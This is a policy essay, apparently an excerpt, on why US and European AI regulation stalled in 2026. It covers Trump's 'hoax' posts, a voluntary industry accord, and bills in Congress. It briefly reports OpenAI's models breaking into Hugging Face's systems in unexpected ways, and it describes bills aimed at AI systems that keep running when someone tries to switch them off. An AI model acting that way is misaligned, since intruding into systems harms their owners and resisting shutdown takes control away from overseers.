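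Colorado has weakened its 2024 AI Act, which was mainly about discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over the law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to the public. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. Doubts about extinction forecasts are very unlikely to have caused the change, because the original law had nothing to do with catastrophe.

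### Europe's postponement

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It also wanted to reduce regulatory costs for European businesses.

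The Act's separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models concern large-scale dangers, including loss of control. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU did not postpone them. If officials had lost faith in warnings of catastrophe, they would more likely have delayed these rules than the ones for hiring software.

### A range of outcomes for governments

Governments also have the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, which sets out the disagreement for them. Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts helped write it. The report describes several ways AI could develop by 2030 but doesn't forecast a date for AGI. Progress could slow or level off because data or energy runs short, continue at its present pace, or accelerate sharply if AI systems speed up AI research. The report also says that experts differ widely about how likely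 people are to lose control of AI.

This avoids what Manski calls dueling certitudes, because an official sees one range and the assumptions behind each part of it. It also means that no single outcome by 2030 could prove the writers wrong. But they attach no probabilities to the paths, so a legislator deciding whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile still has to supply her own.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while one that waits for proof may act too late. The report recommends no particular policy, which probably makes it easier for governments with different aims to accept or to ignore.

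### The president's "hoax"

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Two days later, President Donald Trump responded in a series of posts, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

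He argued in part that the people warning about AI had raised false alarms before. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, he said they were the same people who had said climate change would extinguish the world, and "now they’re on to the next one". In another, quoted in indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'*, he said everyone was supposed to die from extreme heat and asked, "What happened?"

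Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made the argument more fully the next day. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him telling reporters that "we’ve all seen this movie before," in which someone creates a catastrophe, the media get spun up, and everybody says we will all be dead in ten years. He said the hoax was that "you’re not all going to be dead in 10 years."

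These are the clearest cases of senior officials using past alarms to dismiss warnings about AI. Their arguments are poor. Amodei and Coxon are not climate scientists, so even a failed climate forecast would be little evidence about their judgement. Johnson also treated a chance, such as Hubinger's "more than 10%", as a certainty. But both men had some real forecasts to draw on, including the expired climate deadlines that Rode and Fischbeck collected.

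Trump gave other reasons in the same posts. He said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, predicted that AI would be a greater engine of economic development than oil or the internet, and told readers not to kill the golden goose. He also questioned the executives' motives, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. Critics such as Marx distrust the warnings for the opposite reason, suspecting that they make the companies richer.

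### An accord instead of a law

Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and a voluntary accord with AI companies. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

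The latest terms date from 3 December, when US officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

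The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July. A company could adopt all of the controls and still agree with Trump that extinction is a hoax. Like the state laws, the accord relies on audits and internal checks, but it is not binding.

The administration was willing to restrict AI even though it called the danger a hoax. ABC News reports that the government had already imposed a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and that Trump boasted of having stopped the company from doing bad things. But he refused to accept regulation written by others.

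### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed AI measures, some of which depend on forecasts much more than others. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main proposals.

| Proposal | What it would do | Whether it depends on a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | Require incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments | No |
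| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model | Yes, the secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require the ability to shut systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order it | No, the order follows certain catastrophic incidents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Make operators and developers liable for hacking by AI agents | No, the harm has already happened |
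| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Yes, a pause is worth its cost only if the danger is substantial |

The ban would be the most expensive measure and the one that expert disagreement should weaken most. Its sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, avoided some of the difficulty by defining superintelligence by what a system can do, such as speeding up AI research or continuing to run when someone tries to switch it off. An agency could test for those abilities, but not for whether a system that has them would kill anyone.

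The FRONTIER Act's emergency order has a different weakness. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, warns that an administration with wide discretion could use a safety power to punish companies it dislikes. It wants a clear threshold of harm and a hearing before a judge. Someone could share this worry and still believe every warning about AI, so opposition to such a power does not show that the warnings have failed to persuade.

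None of this was likely to pass before the midterm elections on 3 November. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would ask the Senate to pass his own kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. His bill would let the companies control the switch. Kennedy thought passing any broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections, and probably also in the weeks between them and the new Congress. The Straits Times noted that the House was in recess until November. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only plausible action before the vote.

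### After the midterms

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, by 259 seats to 173 in the House, with a few seats not yet counted, and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, the question combined two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many of them may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

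The new Democratic majority cannot legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). If he follows through, he may veto an AI bill for reasons unrelated to AI.

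Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, together drafted the FRONTIER Act, the bill with the best claim to bipartisan support. Their first version would have stopped states from making certain AI rules for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that this version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI, and that Obernolte had not signed on.

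The dispute between them is mostly about whether federal or state rules should prevail. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes the three-year limit on states because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His argument does rest on a forecast about the speed of change, but most optimists would share it.

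As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law. The incoming House leadership was deciding whether to set up a special panel on AI, and some future committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Investigations will probably come before new laws. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

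### Whether experts lost their credibility

Trump's record weakens the explanation that there is no federal law because opposed and failed forecasts have made officials stop listening. His and Johnson's remarks are the best evidence for that explanation, but he revoked the Biden administration's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025, before *AI 2027* and long before the warnings of September 2026. Those forecasts cannot have caused a position he already held, and at most gave him a new way to defend it.

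Other officials moved in the opposite direction. On 16 September, two days after the "hoax" posts, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI development. In November, members of both parties launched an AI safety caucus in the House. This continued interest suggests that contradictory warnings were not wearing out legislators' patience.

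Lost credibility might still affect what legislators propose. Four of the five proposals in the table rely on reporting, audits, liability, or a power to stop a system in an emergency, and the hacking of Hugging Face is an argument for all of them. Sponsors may prefer to cite an incident because nobody can call it a guess. This effect of expert disagreement would be hard to detect in their statements, because a legislator who avoids a disputed forecast has no reason to mention it.

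### China and the industry

Trump has cited rivalry with China as a reason far more consistently than failed forecasts. Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’* reports him saying that the United States must not lose the race. His chip policy fits this reason less well. Lau and colleagues write that in December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A government that wanted above all to stay ahead of China would probably have blocked the sales, although the administration's defenders could argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

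Rivalry with China does not always block legislation, either. In November it was driving a bipartisan proposal to restrict chip exports through the annual defence bill. Speaker Johnson, who dismissed the catastrophe warnings, supported adding restrictions even though they would limit what an American company could sell.

Lobbyists have a mixed record. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in 2026, but he signed it. The association's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption.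 That estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and lawmakers have as much reason to ask for evidence for it as for a p(doom).

The industry is also divided. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a slower pace, while Huang agreed with Trump in a phone call that there was too much alarmism. Trump chose to believe Huang, whose view suited the policy he already had.

### Ordinary delay

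Legislatures reject or ignore most bills on every subject. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) became law. Fiefia withdrew his AI safety bill in Utah earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back. Recesses, elections, committee rivalries and the 60-vote rule would have slowed a federal AI law even if every expert had agreed about the danger.

Delay explains Congress's approach to AI better than it explains the White House's, because the White House has acted against state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force solely to challenge those laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

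What happens in the next Congress will help show which explanation matters more. If a bipartisan bill stalls in committee, ordinary delay will look more important. If it passes and Trump vetoes it, his opposition will have been decisive, whatever his reasons.

He would then have to send Congress his objections, which might again include the climate forecasts. The bills he signs would be a better guide to his motives. If he rejected mandatory audits because he thinks the warnings are false, he should also see little point in the voluntary audits that the companies have promised him. If he accepted a weak federal law that overrode stricter state ones, his main concern would seem to be who makes the rules and how much they cost. The same comparison counted against Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, but it was possible only once there was a second bill.
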